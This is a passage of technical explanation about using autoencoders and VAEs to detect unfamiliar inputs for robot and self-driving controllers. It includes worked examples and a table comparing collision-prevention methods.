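The first autoencoder missed 83 of the unknown digits because it could reconstruct them from the kinds of strokes found in the known ones. Shortening the code to seven numbers, one for each known class, still left 57 undetected. The misses fell to 8 only when the researchers also enlarged the rest of the network. Comparing the classes caught the rest, but it also flagged a fifth of the known digits. The researchers chose the larger network's size by experimenting on this task, so its results are probably somewhat optimistic.

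The equivalent on a robot would be to compare the steering angle for the image with the angle for its copy. In the four-pixel corridor, the poster is missing from the copy, but both angles are the same. The comparison would correctly raise no alarm, whereas squared error raises a false one. The comparison should also catch the 26-degree attack if the copy loses the faint pattern that misled the network. It wouldn't catch the brightly lit wall, because the copy of that image is perfect and the two angles are identical.

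If the controller ignores an obstacle, the two steering angles still match, so this method misses the obstacle, as the saliency map does. The method also needs copies good enough for the controller to drive on. The blurry copies of city streets from the 2019 tests might change the steering by themselves and cause constant alarms. Rausch and colleagues planned to validate the method in real driving but tested it only on digits and letters.

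McAllister and colleagues go a step further and use the copies to make the prediction. Their VAE encodes an unfamiliar image as a distribution over codes, draws several codes and decodes each into an image that resembles the training data. A collision predictor then estimates the time to a crash for every decoded image. When the predictor is an ensemble, disagreement between its networks adds to the spread of the estimates. The car calls for help if

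average time to a crash − β × standard deviation < 2 seconds

where a larger β makes it more cautious.

Suppose the car enters a building with a black ceiling. The decoded images may show white or grey ceilings, but they all show the same clear corridor and give an estimate of about 6 seconds. The standard deviation is close to zero, and the car drives on. Now suppose the car meets an unfamiliar object. Seven of ten decoded images show a clear corridor and give an estimate of 6 seconds, while three show an obstacle and give an estimate of 1 second. The average is 4.5 seconds and the standard deviation is 2.3. With β = 1.5, subtracting 1.5 standard deviations from the average leaves about 1 second, and the car calls for help.

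The researchers tested this on the real car's recordings, all from an unfamiliar building, so recognising the change of building did not help. The table shows the share of crashes each method prevented when the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single collision network | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Single network, plus the VAE's novelty score | 81.3% | 62.0% | 7.6% |
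| Single network, using decoded images | 87.5% | 76.1% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble, using decoded images | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

Images from the VAE helped the collision network, but adding a novelty score from the same VAE did harm. At 90%, the score reduced the share of crashes prevented from about half to less than one in twelve, which is below what random calls for help would be expected to prevent. Scores for images from the two buildings also overlapped considerably, so they were a poor indicator even of which building the car was in.

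However, the decoded images helped only modestly. They prevented about two more crashes in a hundred at 50%, but at 90% they made no difference to the single network and made the ensemble slightly worse. A car that needs help half of the time isn't very useful, so the 90% column is closer to what a designer would want. Most of the protection at 90% came from predicting collisions directly and using an ensemble, neither of which needs an autoencoder.

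The method also depends on an encoder trained only on familiar images, and McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that its output may be unpredictable on unfamiliar images. In their real-car examples, the decoded images often changed the colour or shine of the floor but kept doors and other objects. In simulation, uncertainty rose when traffic cones came into view. But if the encoder encoded a new obstacle as empty floor, every decoded image would show an empty floor, and the collision network would confidently predict that the path was clear.
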